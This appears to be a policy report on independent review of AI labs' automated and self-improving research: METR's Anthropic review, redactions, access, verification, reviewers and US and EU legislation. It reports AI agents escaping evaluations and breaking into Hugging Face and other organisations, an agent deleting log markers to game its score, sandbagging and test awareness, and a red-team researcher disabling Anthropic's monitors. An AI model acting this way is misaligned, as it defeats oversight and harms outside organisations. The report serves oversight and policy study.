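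METR had done this kind of comparison before, when Anthropic shared drafts with and without redactions for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR warned then that its review practices would not be robust against a developer that tried to game the review. In early 2026, METR examined a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage Anthropic's work, and then a revised draft (METR, 2026).

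In a further review, METR found that Anthropic's February report on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. METR then wrote an updated review of the changes it expected Anthropic to make. So a reviewer with no power to block anything can still get a company to improve its argument. However, the February report relied substantially on unpublished evidence, and METR (2026) did not examine whether Anthropic was right to withhold it.

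METR's verdict on the models of 15 July appeared 113 days later. By then Anthropic had finished training at least two newer internal models, one in August or September and another in September or October, according to dates in The Indian Express. Readers could use the review to judge whether to believe the August report, but its conclusion about risk no longer covered Anthropic's latest systems. METR's other report, on acceleration, did include the newer models.

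### Total and AI-attributable acceleration

In September Anthropic said it had not seen a sustained twofold acceleration attributable to AI. Less than two months later, METR estimated that progress was about twice as fast. Both can be true, because METR's figure includes every cause of faster progress, while Anthropic's statement covers only the part attributable to AI.

Suppose Anthropic used to make one unit of progress a month and now makes 1.9. If AI caused 80% of the extra 0.9, it added 0.72 and other changes added 0.18. Without AI, the company would make 1.18 units a month, so AI makes it about 1.6 times as fast (1.9/1.18). That is below two and close to Anthropic's September estimate, which thezvi reports as at least 1.5.

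AI's effect could also be larger than the total. Research often gets harder as the easier ideas run out, which is partly why METR had thought a clear acceleration would be surprising. If Anthropic's progress would have slowed to 0.9 units a month without AI, a total of 1.9 means AI makes it about 2.1 times as fast. A reviewer choosing between these cases has to estimate what would have happened without AI, which no record shows.

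The difference in definitions therefore resolves the contradiction but only part of the disagreement. METR thought Anthropic might have crossed its threshold by July, before the September statement. A company and its reviewer can avoid some of this confusion by always giving both quantities, with the period and models they cover.

### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public. METR could disclose that Anthropic had used this right, and whether a finding depended on the redacted material. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages. It could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted what METR called "a majority of the evidence we found most informative".

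METR published a table of what it could and couldn't discuss. Bot Mutiny reports that the material METR couldn't discuss includes estimates of progress in algorithms, intermediate measurements, forecasts, and details of the bottlenecks. Readers can see that METR found no major bottleneck, for example, but not what it examined to reach that conclusion. As a result, METR wrote, the public must rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

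Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat reproduces. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check. But he argued that the causes of the speed-up are commercially sensitive, and that publishing them could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risk METR is worried about. He thought Anthropic had decided correctly, but said it was still weighing the arguments.

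The safety argument for secrecy is reasonable. If a training method has doubled the pace of research at one lab, publishing it could double the pace elsewhere. But the argument applies to nearly all good evidence of acceleration, since the details that best explain a speed-up are also the most useful to a competitor. If labs applied it consistently, the public could never check the most important findings. The commercial argument is a weaker reason for secrecy on a matter of public safety, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that same month.

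Anthropic did not suppress METR's unfavorable conclusions, though. METR published its finding that the August report understated the acceleration, along with its complaint about the redactions. That Anthropic invited METR in and let it publish these criticisms suggests the company wanted more than praise.

### How much access is enough

Reviewers have worked with several levels of access, and each lets them check different claims.

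| What the reviewer gets | Example | What the reviewer can check | What remains hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model to test before release | METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol | What that version can do | How the company uses it in research |
| A model, its written reasoning, and the company's answers to questions | METR's test of GPT-5 in 2025 | Whether the model cheats or seems to hold back | Whether the company's answers are true |
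| The private version of a company's report | METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports | Whether the public version is fair | Anything the company left out of both versions |
| Research records and interviews | METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic | How fast research is moving, and possible reasons | How the models behave when an outsider tests them |
| Work on the company's own systems | A METR researcher's test of Anthropic's monitors | Whether safeguards work in practice | Whether they still work after the reviewer leaves |

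The last kind of access can uncover problems that would not appear in any document. METR (2026) describes how one of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic, playing the part of a misbehaving AI model. The researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. However, the researcher planned the attacks in private notes, and METR concluded that monitors reading those notes would have caught the attempt almost immediately. Current models would therefore find it very hard to do the same, because the company can monitor their reasoning. Readers would not have learned either of these findings from a company's statement that it monitors its agents.

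METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems, ran a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI and found vulnerabilities in how OpenAI monitors its internal agents. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected systems in use, but METR has not verified this. An agreement could address this by letting the reviewer return to test the fixes.

For reviewing automated AI research, a lab's records may be more informative than access to the model's weights. A reviewer with the weights can run as many tests as the computing budget allows, retrain the model to reveal hidden abilities, and examine its internal activity. But to learn who designed the model, the reviewer needs logs of the experiments, the changes to training code and the approvals by staff. If a system edits its own weights, a reviewer needs both the logs and the weights, because the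 logs show which edits the system made and only tests on the weights can show their effects.

### Is the tested model the one in use?

A lab can send a reviewer one version of a model and give its own researchers another without intending to deceive anyone. It may train the model further after the test, or let staff use a version with fewer safeguards. The internal version may also have better tools and far more computing power for each problem.

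Reviewers could check part of what a lab reports with a cryptographic hash, a short string that a program calculates from a file. Changing a single weight would produce a different string. The reviewer records the hash of the model under test and later compares it with the hash of the model on the lab's servers. If they match, the weights are the same. A self-improving system would produce a new hash each time it edited its weights, so the lab would have to keep a dated list of hashes, which would also show how often the system had changed.

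A hash of the model doesn't cover the software around it. In the Mendel Gödel Machine experiment, changes to that software alone nearly doubled the score on a programming benchmark. The reviewer would also need hashes of the prompts and tools, and an independent party would have to calculate all the hashes on the lab's servers. Otherwise the lab could send the reviewer the expected hashes even if it was running something else.

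### Who calculated the figures?

METR did its own analysis of Anthropic's acceleration, but Anthropic supplied the benchmark scores. A reviewer can check such scores by rerunning a random sample of the tests. If a laboratory had misreported one score in ten, a reviewer who reran 20 tests would have an 88% chance of including at least one misreported score. METR could not do this for the unreleased models without access to them.

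Reruns would not reveal what the laboratory had left out. Bot Mutiny reports that halfway through the project, before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and improving its models' capabilities. Anthropic may have had a good reason. But if a laboratory can withdraw a question after the work begins, readers will wonder what the check would have found, and METR could tell them only that it had not taken place.

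A laboratory might overstate its progress to impress investors, or understate it to stay below its own safety threshold. A reviewer should therefore be as sceptical of a surprisingly low figure as of a high one. The best protection is to settle the questions, the records and the method of calculation before either side knows the results.

The public also needs some way to judge the reviewer. METR disclosed that one member of its team had received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed this person's work. It also acknowledged that criticising a company's redactions could affect METR's future access. These disclosures help readers look for bias, but nobody outside METR and Anthropic can repeat the central analysis.

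### A model that recognises a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can distort results. A model might follow rules during a test that it breaks in actual use, or it might deliberately do badly to appear less capable than it is. Deliberate underperformance would be especially harmful in a review of self-improvement, because a model that hid its research skills could be rated below a capability threshold, leaving the laboratory without the safeguards that the threshold requires.

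Testers can check a model's written reasoning for signs that it is underperforming on purpose. When METR tested GPT-5 in 2025, it had an AI system review the model's reasoning. The review helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose, and it also detected many cases of cheating, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). METR warned that the approach would need considerable work as models became more capable, and today's models are much more capable than GPT-5.

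The method works only if the written reasoning reflects what the model is doing reasonably well. If a developer had trained the model to make its reasoning look harmless, the reviewer could read all of it and learn little. METR therefore gave OpenAI an "assurance checklist", a set of questions about whether its results might be misleading. OpenAI's answers increased METR's confidence, but they were still the company's own statements about its work. An evaluator with access to the training records could verify some of them.

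A reviewer could also compare a model's behaviour under examination with records of its ordinary work, where it has less reason to suspect a test. A large difference would be a warning, although a model that always acted as if it were being tested would show none. If transcripts of old tests get into a self-improving system's training data, each new model may become better at recognising the next test.

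### Standards for access and reporting

Common rules could save each reviewer from negotiating every term from scratch. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that test AI systems, has a standard called AEF-1 that sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations, including access to the system and disclosure of how the evaluation was done. Such a standard is most useful before work starts, when an evaluator can still decline a job on worse terms. Readers can also ask why a laboratory chose an evaluator who accepted worse terms.

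A minimum standard for access and disclosure would have changed less in METR's case, because METR already had unusually good access and the right to reveal that redactions had occurred. With disclosure rules, readers can see that evidence is missing, but they still don't have it. The rules would help more if a reviewer published a favourable verdict without mentioning that the company had edited the report. Laboratories might also treat the minimum standard as a maximum. They could tell an evaluator who needs months of research records that a few weeks with the finished model already meets the standard.

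Companies also often publish a score without enough detail to interpret it, and reporting standards address this. STREAM, a reporting standard that researchers proposed in 2025, covers tests of chemical and biological abilities. It sets out what a company should report about each test, such as how the testers built it, how they got the model to perform at its best and how well people do on the same questions.

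A version for AI research would have to cover more than tests. It could require a company to state how it treats cheating, since METR's result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on that choice. It could also require any company that reports an acceleration to give a central estimate, its range, the comparison period and the share due to AI. Under that rule, Anthropic could not have written only that the speed-up was "not yet" twofold. A reporting standard gives a reviewer precise claims to check and makes vague answers easier to notice, though it can't show that the figures are true.

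### Testing without revealing secrets

Laboratories might accept closer checks if the reviewer could run them without taking any secrets away. The American government's AI testing centre at NIST has worked on this with OpenMined, a non-profit that develops software for analysing data that its owner doesn't want to share. One technique uses a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer that even the machine's owner can't read:

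1. The laboratory and the reviewer agree on a program that will run the test, and both inspect its code.
2. The laboratory encrypts its model and the reviewer encrypts the test questions.
3. The enclave produces a signed statement that identifies the program it has loaded. Each side checks the statement and then releases the key to its own material.
4. The program runs the test and sends out only the results that both sides agreed to share.

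The laboratory never sees the questions, so it can't train its next model on them, and the reviewer never gets the weights. The program could also release the model's hash, which the reviewer could compare with the hash of the model that staff use.

The same arrangement could work on research records. A reviewer's program could count from a laboratory's logs how many changes to the training code an AI system wrote, and how many of those a person had examined, without showing anyone the code. The disclosures in H.R. 10180 include an estimate of unreviewed work but no way of checking it, and this count could provide one. The count would still be wrong if the laboratory loaded incomplete logs, so the reviewer would have to compare them with something else, such as the computing power the laboratory had paid for.

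Confidential testing can also hide the evidence a reviewer most needs. METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating because it could examine what the model had done, and a program that released only the final score would have missed it. The reviewer would need at least a sample of full transcripts, which the laboratory might consider secret. Interviews are even harder to replace, because no program would have included a question to an Anthropic researcher about which experiments people used to skip.

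None of these methods would have let the public read METR's missing evidence. A simpler remedy is for laboratories to agree to publish the material they redacted after, say, a year, unless they can explain to the reviewer why a particular item is still dangerous. Details of a training method probably lose much of their commercial value by then, given how quickly new models arrive, and readers could at least check the reviewer's judgment later. In the meantime, a second evaluator could read the complete report under the same confidentiality terms and state publicly whether the evidence supports the conclusions.

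## Who could carry out the review, and can they do it safely and independently?

A laboratory could choose among five kinds of reviewer: the American government's testing centre, its British counterpart, non-profits such as METR, evaluators that charge a fee, and outsiders who work inside the laboratory. None combines secure funding, expert staff, full access and independence. Testing has also become dangerous, because in 2026 several companies' models escaped from tests and reached other organisations' computers.

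### The American testing centre

CAISSI is the obvious candidate because it already has agreements with five laboratories, but it is struggling. In early November 2026, it had no permanent director, had a budget of $10 million a year, and had stopped publishing its assessments of AI systems, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*.

Collin Burns lost his post as director of the centre in April, within days of taking it. The White House had discovered that he used to work for Anthropic, according to a Washington Post account cited in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official, replaced him and resigned in July after three months. Arvind Raman has run the centre since then while also directing NIST.

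Burns's removal illustrates a wider hiring problem. Most people who understand automated AI research learned about it at one of the few laboratories that do it. If the centre rejects everyone who has worked at a laboratory, it will struggle to find reviewers who can understand a laboratory's records. But if it hires such people freely, some may go easy on former colleagues or hope to return. A reasonable compromise is to hire them but bar them from reviewing their former employers for a few years.

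The centre used to publish technical assessments of Chinese models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, though it revealed little about its methods, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*. In August members of Congress began asking why it had stopped. Without the reports, outsiders can't judge how good the tests are, and a laboratory that does well gets no public credit.

The centre has probably also moved closer to the White House, because two reports with different sources agree on the direction of the change, although its exact form is unclear. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report in The Information that three of the centre's senior officials would answer to Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official attributed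 the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department, to which the centre belongs. A month later, the Associated Press cited two unnamed former officials who described a looser arrangement, in which the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre. In a statement, it pointed instead to Trump's new Super Intelligence Force, under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and to a report on AI risks that Trump has commissioned from his science and technology advisers. Stan (2026), in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, notes that the force has no statutory authority. It may coordinate federal agencies, but it can't require a laboratory to submit a model.

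Critics fear that the White House will alter or mute the centre's findings to suit the industry. Others think the closer link could bring the centre more attention and money, both of which it needs. When the White House launched an AI cybersecurity programme called Gold Eagle in July, it named the Commerce Department as a participant but left out the centre. But more attention wouldn't help the centre as a reviewer of self-improving systems if the White House kept the findings to itself.

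### What more money could buy

Congress has never formally authorised the centre, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. An administration can therefore easily rename or reorganise it, and the current one has renamed it twice. Two House texts from June 2026 would give the centre a legal basis.

The larger one is the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft by Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican. It would authorise $100 million a year for the centre from 2027 to 2029. The centre would write voluntary standards for AI security, evaluate AI systems and monitor AI's progress.

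The House Science Committee unanimously approved a narrower bill by Obernolte on 25 June. It would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, which Obernolte called "insufficient", according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). He proposed raising the amount to $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right figure. He also withdrew a proposal to lift the bill's cap on how many technical experts the centre could hire.

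The Associated Press reports that the centre's present budget is about one-eighth of UK AISI's, which implies that the British institute receives roughly $80 million a year. The larger House figure would give the American centre slightly more than that, and the smaller one would give it a quarter as much. Either figure would only be an authorisation, and Congress would still have to provide the money each year. At least one laboratory, OpenAI, has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

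The draft has since become H.R. 9925, the FRONTIER Act, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). One of its two sponsors, Trahan, is reworking the bill to add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement, and may go ahead without the other, Obernolte, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* by Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026). Before Democrats take control of the House on 3 January, House Republicans hope to pass an AI bill with $100 million a year for the centre, according to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). It is unclear which text they would put to a vote.

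METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic took a little over half a person-year, which gives some idea of how much work a review of automated research takes. Repeating it every quarter at six laboratories would take about 13 person-years annually. If each reviewer cost $400,000 a year, the total would be about $5 million, which is half of CAISSI's current budget but a twentieth of $100 million. This estimate is low because Anthropic's staff helped METR and a less experienced team would be slower. Even so, money may be a smaller obstacle than finding 13 people with the right skills and persuading the laboratories to let them in.

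More money would not make the centre independent either. A fixed term for the director and a duty to publish assessments would do more to protect unwelcome findings, but FedScoop's account of the draft mentions neither.

### Britain's institute and private evaluators

UK AISI has more money than CAISI and does not answer to the White House, but it also relies on voluntary agreements, and most of the leading laboratories are American. A laboratory might let UK AISI test a finished model but hesitate to show a foreign government how it does research, and American officials might object if the laboratory shared this. UK AISI is therefore better placed to measure a model's research ability than to find out how much research AI does inside the company.

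METR takes no payment from the companies it studies, but it accepts computing credit and free access to their models. Running an advanced model on long tasks is expensive, so this help is valuable to a non-profit. METR could perhaps pay for computing another way, but it couldn't replace the access, and the Associated Press notes that AI companies can limit what outside evaluators see or stop using them altogether. METR has criticised Anthropic in public despite this risk, which is good evidence of its independence so far. But Anthropic can still end the arrangement, and readers can't see which questions an evaluator decided not to ask.

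A commercial evaluator depends on the laboratory for its fees as well as its access. It may lose its next contract if it rejects a doubtful system, and nobody may find out if it approves one. Accountants have the same conflict of interest when they audit the companies that hire them, but their clients' accounts are at least public. Audits under the White House Accord can stay private, so an outsider would have trouble noticing a lenient one.

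Laboratories could reduce this conflict by paying for several years in advance, so that an unfavourable report didn't cost the evaluator its next fee. They could also pay into a common fund and let someone else assign the evaluators. NDTV reports that Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, has proposed a similar arrangement, an independent, industry-led body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American stockbrokers. Brokers fund that authority collectively, so no single firm can punish it by withholding a fee. Such a body could still be too lenient with the AI industry as a whole, and laboratories could leave it if membership were voluntary, as it isn't for brokers.

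Evaluators embedded in a company see more of its work than other reviewers do, but they are also more exposed to its influence. They work beside its staff every day, may want a job there, and need its permission to stay. An outside organisation could reduce that influence by paying them, rotating them between laboratories and deciding what they publish.

Logan Koepke of the non-profit Upturn asked the Associated Press what role government testing would still play with so many private evaluators at work. In MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, Representative Josh Gottheimer argues that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. He was promoting his own bill, which would assign the reviews to the NSA, but his point about clearances holds for hacking and weapons, where some of the best tests are secret. It is much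 weaker for self-improvement, where the main evidence is the laboratory's own records.

| Reviewer | Legal standing | Money | Skills | Access | Depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI | Commerce Department unit without its own statute | $10 million a year | Testing models for hacking and weapons risks | Unreleased models, often with fewer safeguards | The administration and the laboratories' consent |
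| UK AISI | British government body with voluntary agreements | About eight times CAISSI's budget | Testing frontier models | Models that companies agree to share | The British government and the laboratories' consent |
| METR | Private non-profit working by agreement | No fees from laboratories, but free model use and computing credit | Measuring long tasks and the pace of AI research | At Anthropic, research records and interviews | Donors and the laboratories' consent |
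| Commercial evaluators | Private contractors | Fees from the laboratory | Vary with the firm | Whatever the contract allows | The client |
| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders working inside by agreement | Varies with the employer | Vary with the project | At OpenAI, code, saved models, training data and staff | The host laboratory |

The most practical arrangement for now is to divide the work. Non-profits and embedded evaluators could examine the research records, while government testers could run the secret tests and receive the other reviewers' full findings. This would use CAISI's agreements and clearances without relying on it for expertise it may not have. Findings would also be harder to suppress, because more than one organisation would know about them.

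### When a test causes the harm

All of these reviewers would sometimes need to run a powerful model, and several companies lost control of their models in 2026 while doing so. In July, an autonomous agent built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. The attack began in OpenAI's internal evaluation of an unreleased model. Broadband Breakfast quotes OpenAI as saying that the evaluation "prompts models to pursue advanced exploitation", but OpenAI had not asked for an attack on a real company.

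Anthropic disclosed later that month that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, in cases dating back to April. Meta and Google also disclosed cases. By the end of August, Anthropic had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. These were sensible precautions, but they show that a testing accident can interrupt the review of other models too.

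A test can be more dangerous than ordinary use. Testers often remove a model's safeguards and encourage it to behave as harmfully as it can, and they may be among the first people to work with it. They also give it tools, because without them they can't see much of what an agent can do. Adding more outside reviewers means running such models in more places, some less secure than the laboratory. This is a good reason to have reviewers test the model on the laboratory's own isolated machines or in a secure government facility.

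Proposed laws can fail to cover these accidents. Two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, which would require companies to report serious incidents to the Department of Homeland Security. But the bill covers only incidents that happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and only systems that a company offers to others. The Hugging Face breach began in a structured test of an unreleased model. The department doesn't need a report of every simulated attack, so an exemption for those tests makes sense, but it should end when an agent reaches a real organisation's systems.

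Testers also have trouble noticing when something has gone wrong. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor told the Associated Press that there is still no standard process for testing how safely agents act in the real world. If an agent books the right flight, a test that checks only the booking will pass the agent even if it made a serious mistake along the way. To catch a breach early, a reviewer has to watch each step as the test runs.

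### The October 2026 practices

On 16 October, CAISSI, the NSA's AI security centre and the cybersecurity agency CISA published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train and evaluate highly capable agents. The practices are mainly for models that are not yet public or that have reduced safeguards. According to The Vanguard USA, CyberScoop described them as the most detailed federal cybersecurity guidance on the closed environments where companies test models.

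The practices concern what the agencies call a "control incident", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that break the limits its operator set on its task or weaken human oversight. The table summarises what the agencies ask for at each stage and suggests what a reviewer of a self-modifying agent would need to add.

| Stage | What the agencies ask for | What to add for a self-modifying agent |
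|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Give the agent only the access its task requires, send network traffic through a monitored gateway, and attack the controls before relying on them | Keep the controls outside the code that the agent can edit |
| Detection | Define what each agent may do, plant decoys that reveal when one has gone too far, and test the monitors | Repeat these checks when the agent gains a new tool |
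| Response | Have a plan to shut the agent down if it does something unintended or if a monitor fails, and preserve the evidence | Preserve every earlier version, since the fault may have begun long before the incident |
| Recovery | Confirm that monitors, logs, network limits and shutdown controls work before restarting | Find a version from before the fault to restart from |
| Reporting | Tell CAISSI and the NSA about incidents and near-misses, and the public where appropriate | Say which later versions inherited the fault |

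The Darwin Gödel Machine shows why these additions matter. Under the October practices, tampering with a monitor should lead to a shutdown. But one agent deleted log markers from code it could edit, which improved its score, and the score was the only automatic check. A reviewer would have needed a separate program to detect that the markers were gone.

The agencies' definition of an incident is also harder to apply to an agent told to improve itself. If testers tell it to raise its score by any means, they could later argue that almost anything it did followed their instructions. It helps that the definition covers breaches of both implicit and explicit policies, but testers would avoid most of the argument by listing the forbidden changes before they start.

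The agencies recommend single-use machines where possible, so that nothing an agent leaves behind can affect the next test. But a self-modifying agent can't improve unless it carries its changes from one round to the next. Reviewers could save the agent's files after each round, check them and load them onto a new machine. This would slow the test, but it would stop the agent from leaving a program running unnoticed. The agencies also ask operators to pay particular attention to any way an agent could copy a model's weights or run a model without monitoring. A copy that left the test could keep changing itself without anyone checking the changes.

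Under the same practices, training runs and evaluations should start or resume only if senior leaders are satisfied with the level of risk, and independent auditors should assess the controls. In an outside review, leaders at both organisations may need to approve the test, because the laboratory owns the model and the reviewer designs the test. A small evaluator is unlikely to have a separate security team, which is another reason to run the riskiest tests at the laboratory.

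These practices are voluntary, and companies decide for themselves whether to report a near-miss. CAISSI's position is also awkward because it helped write the practices, receives the reports and runs its own tests. If one of those tests went wrong, it would be reporting to itself and the NSA. A laboratory and its reviewer can settle some of these problems in their agreement by naming an outside investigator and deciding who may stop the test. They should also decide who will warn an organisation if the agent gets into its computers.

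## Would compulsory review remove the obstacles?

A law could stop laboratories from refusing review and give reviewers a right to see the laboratories' records. But it can't make self-improvement easy to measure or supply reviewers who don't yet exist. No American state law yet requires an outsider to examine a self-improving system before the laboratory starts using it.

### What the states require

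California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, does at least cover internal research. It applies to developers that use more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model, with heavier duties for those whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. According to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), these large developers must:

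- publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and a report before they deploy each new or substantially modified model;
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they specify;
- report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

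The second duty covers models that nobody outside the company has used. But the summaries are confidential, according to Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, so the public can't tell whether any mention automated research. The summaries also concern catastrophes, not the pace of research. American state bills typically define a catastrophe as more than 50 to 100 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. A company whose research had doubled in speed would have to report the change only if it thought the speed-up made such a catastrophe more likely.

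The definition of an incident is narrow too. Losing control of a model counts if someone dies or is injured, and deception counts if the model uses it to get around its developer's safety controls. An agent that broke into another company, as OpenAI's did in July, might not qualify if it injured nobody and didn't deceive its developer.

California adopted two laws on AI auditors in 2026. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent audits of AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of auditors and sets standards for their independence. As CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* describes them, the laws govern how auditors work but don't require a laboratory to hire one.

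Illinois requires large developers to hire an independent auditor. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in July 2026, and annual audits begin on 1 January 2028, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*. The attorney general and the state's emergency agency will receive the full audit report, while the public gets a redacted summary, so officials will see evidence a company would rather keep private. However, the auditor checks whether the laboratory has followed its own safety framework. If the framework doesn't mention how much research AI does, the auditor has no clear reason to ask about it.

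New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act also covers risks from internal use and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. CSIS reports that an early version required outside evaluation, but after fierce opposition the final text only required developers to disclose whether they had used it.

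### What the European Union can demand

The EU AI Act gives regulators stronger powers over general-purpose models, including those that American companies sell in Europe. Articles 91 to 93 let the European Commission demand documents, evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so, and order a company to restrict or withdraw it. Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. CSIS finds that the European rules cover more models and more kinds of harm than any American state law, although they don't make outside evaluation routine.

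A reviewer of automated research would find these powers useful, because the Commission can use them without a laboratory's consent. But the powers apply to models on the European market. They probably don't cover a research model that never leaves a laboratory in California, and the Act's exemption for scientific research could protect a similar model in Europe.

### The federal bills

Congress had passed none of the following proposals by early December 2026.

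| Proposal | What it would require | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, S. 2938 (Hawley and Blumenthal) | Developers take part in federal testing and hand over code, data and weights on request | In a Senate committee; sponsors asked for a vote in September 2026 |
| AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917 (Lieu and Moran) | Companies keep the ability to shut systems down and report serious incidents within 15 days | In a House committee |
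| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 (Obernolte and Trahan) | Audits and incident reports; the Commerce Secretary may suspend even internal use if catastrophe is imminent | Introduced; Trahan is revising it |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders and Casar) | Advanced AI development pauses until a new agency has safety rules and a review process | Introduced in September 2026 |
| Human Control Over AI Act (Khanna) | No self-improving models until federal safeguards exist and an agency approves | Planned; not introduced by mid-November |

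Under the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a developer that refused to take part in the testing programme would pay at least $1 million a day and couldn't deploy its system. The bill sets no pass mark, so a developer that took part could release its model even after a bad result. The programme would also report to Congress on what the tested systems could do to automate AI development.

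*The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), from MIRI, a non-profit that works on AI's catastrophic risks, supports the bill but criticizes it for not requiring disclosure before training or internal use. The bill may reach slightly further than that criticism implies, because a company counts as a developer once it takes steps to start a training run, and the fine applies to any developer that withholds information officials have requested. Officials could perhaps ask about an internal system if they knew it existed.

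The incident reporting in the bill that Representative Nathaniel Moran co-sponsors would help less. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic Leadership* (2026), a system is covered only if its training cost over $100 million in computing and an operator offering it to others earned at least $500 million from it the year before. A new research model that only staff use has earned nothing, so its accidents would go unreported.

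Representative Ro Khanna's plan is the only one in the table designed around self-improvement. Stan (2026) reports in *'Civilizational extinction risk': Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act* that the plan would prohibit models that recursively improve themselves, or that change their own goals or shutdown controls. A new agency would license training as well as deployment, and auditors inside each frontier laboratory would report to it. Staff who disabled safeguards could face criminal penalties.

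What such a ban covers depends heavily on how it defines its target. Khanna described the target as AI that people no longer train, and said this was not yet possible, according to IANS's *Congressman Ro Khanna seeks US-China AI treaty*. By that description, Anthropic's research would be legal today because people still supervise it. But a ban on any model that improves itself could cover a student's copy of the Darwin Gödel Machine. Congress would have to decide how much human involvement is enough, a question H.R. 10180 leaves open when it refers to "human review".

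None of these proposals is likely to become law quickly. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027 but will have 56 senators, and most legislation needs 60 votes in the Senate. Trump could also veto a bill. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that bipartisan Senate talks had stalled by late September, and AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) found no consensus in December on which ideas should go into a law.

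Lawmakers also disagree about whether federal rules should override state ones. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from adding duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting. Trahan has since proposed keeping state laws that protect people better than the federal law would. Without that change, a weak federal law could leave less oversight than Illinois has already enacted.

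### Which obstacles a legal duty would remove

| Obstacle | What a law could remove | What it would shift | What it would leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incentive | The choice to refuse, and a rival's advantage from refusing | Effort goes into disclosing as little as the law allows | Fear of leaks and lawsuits |
| Verification | The laboratory's control over access | Disputes move to which records the law covers | Models that recognise tests |
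| Timing | The laboratory's choice of date | The review moves to the date in the statute | Changes after the review |
| Measurement | Different definitions at different laboratories | Laboratories gain a reason to game the official figure | No good way to isolate AI's contribution |
| Capacity | Little, unless the law also provides money | The shortage moves to regulators and auditors | Too few experts |

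A mandate helps most with incentives. Under a voluntary scheme, a laboratory that accepts a 30-day review can lose a month to a rival that refuses, whereas a law can make both wait. A mandate would also settle the antitrust question, since companies that obey a federal statute haven't agreed among themselves to hold back products. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that Senator Richard Blumenthal dismissed the White House's "morally binding" pledge at a hearing on 30 September, arguing that companies could simply stop being morally bound.

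The penalty has to be large enough, though. In the economists' model of disclosure, a seller stays silent if its quality is below 2*c*, where *c* is the cost of disclosing. A penalty *f* for silence lowers the cut-off to 2(*c* − *f*). If *c* is 0.2, the worst 40% stay silent without a penalty, the worst 20% with a penalty of 0.1, and nobody with a penalty of 0.2. A fine that is too small therefore fails to make the worst laboratories disclose. SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is less than 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. Refusing to take part in the Hawley-Blumenthal programme for 30 days would cost at least $30 million, and the ban on deployment would probably hurt more.

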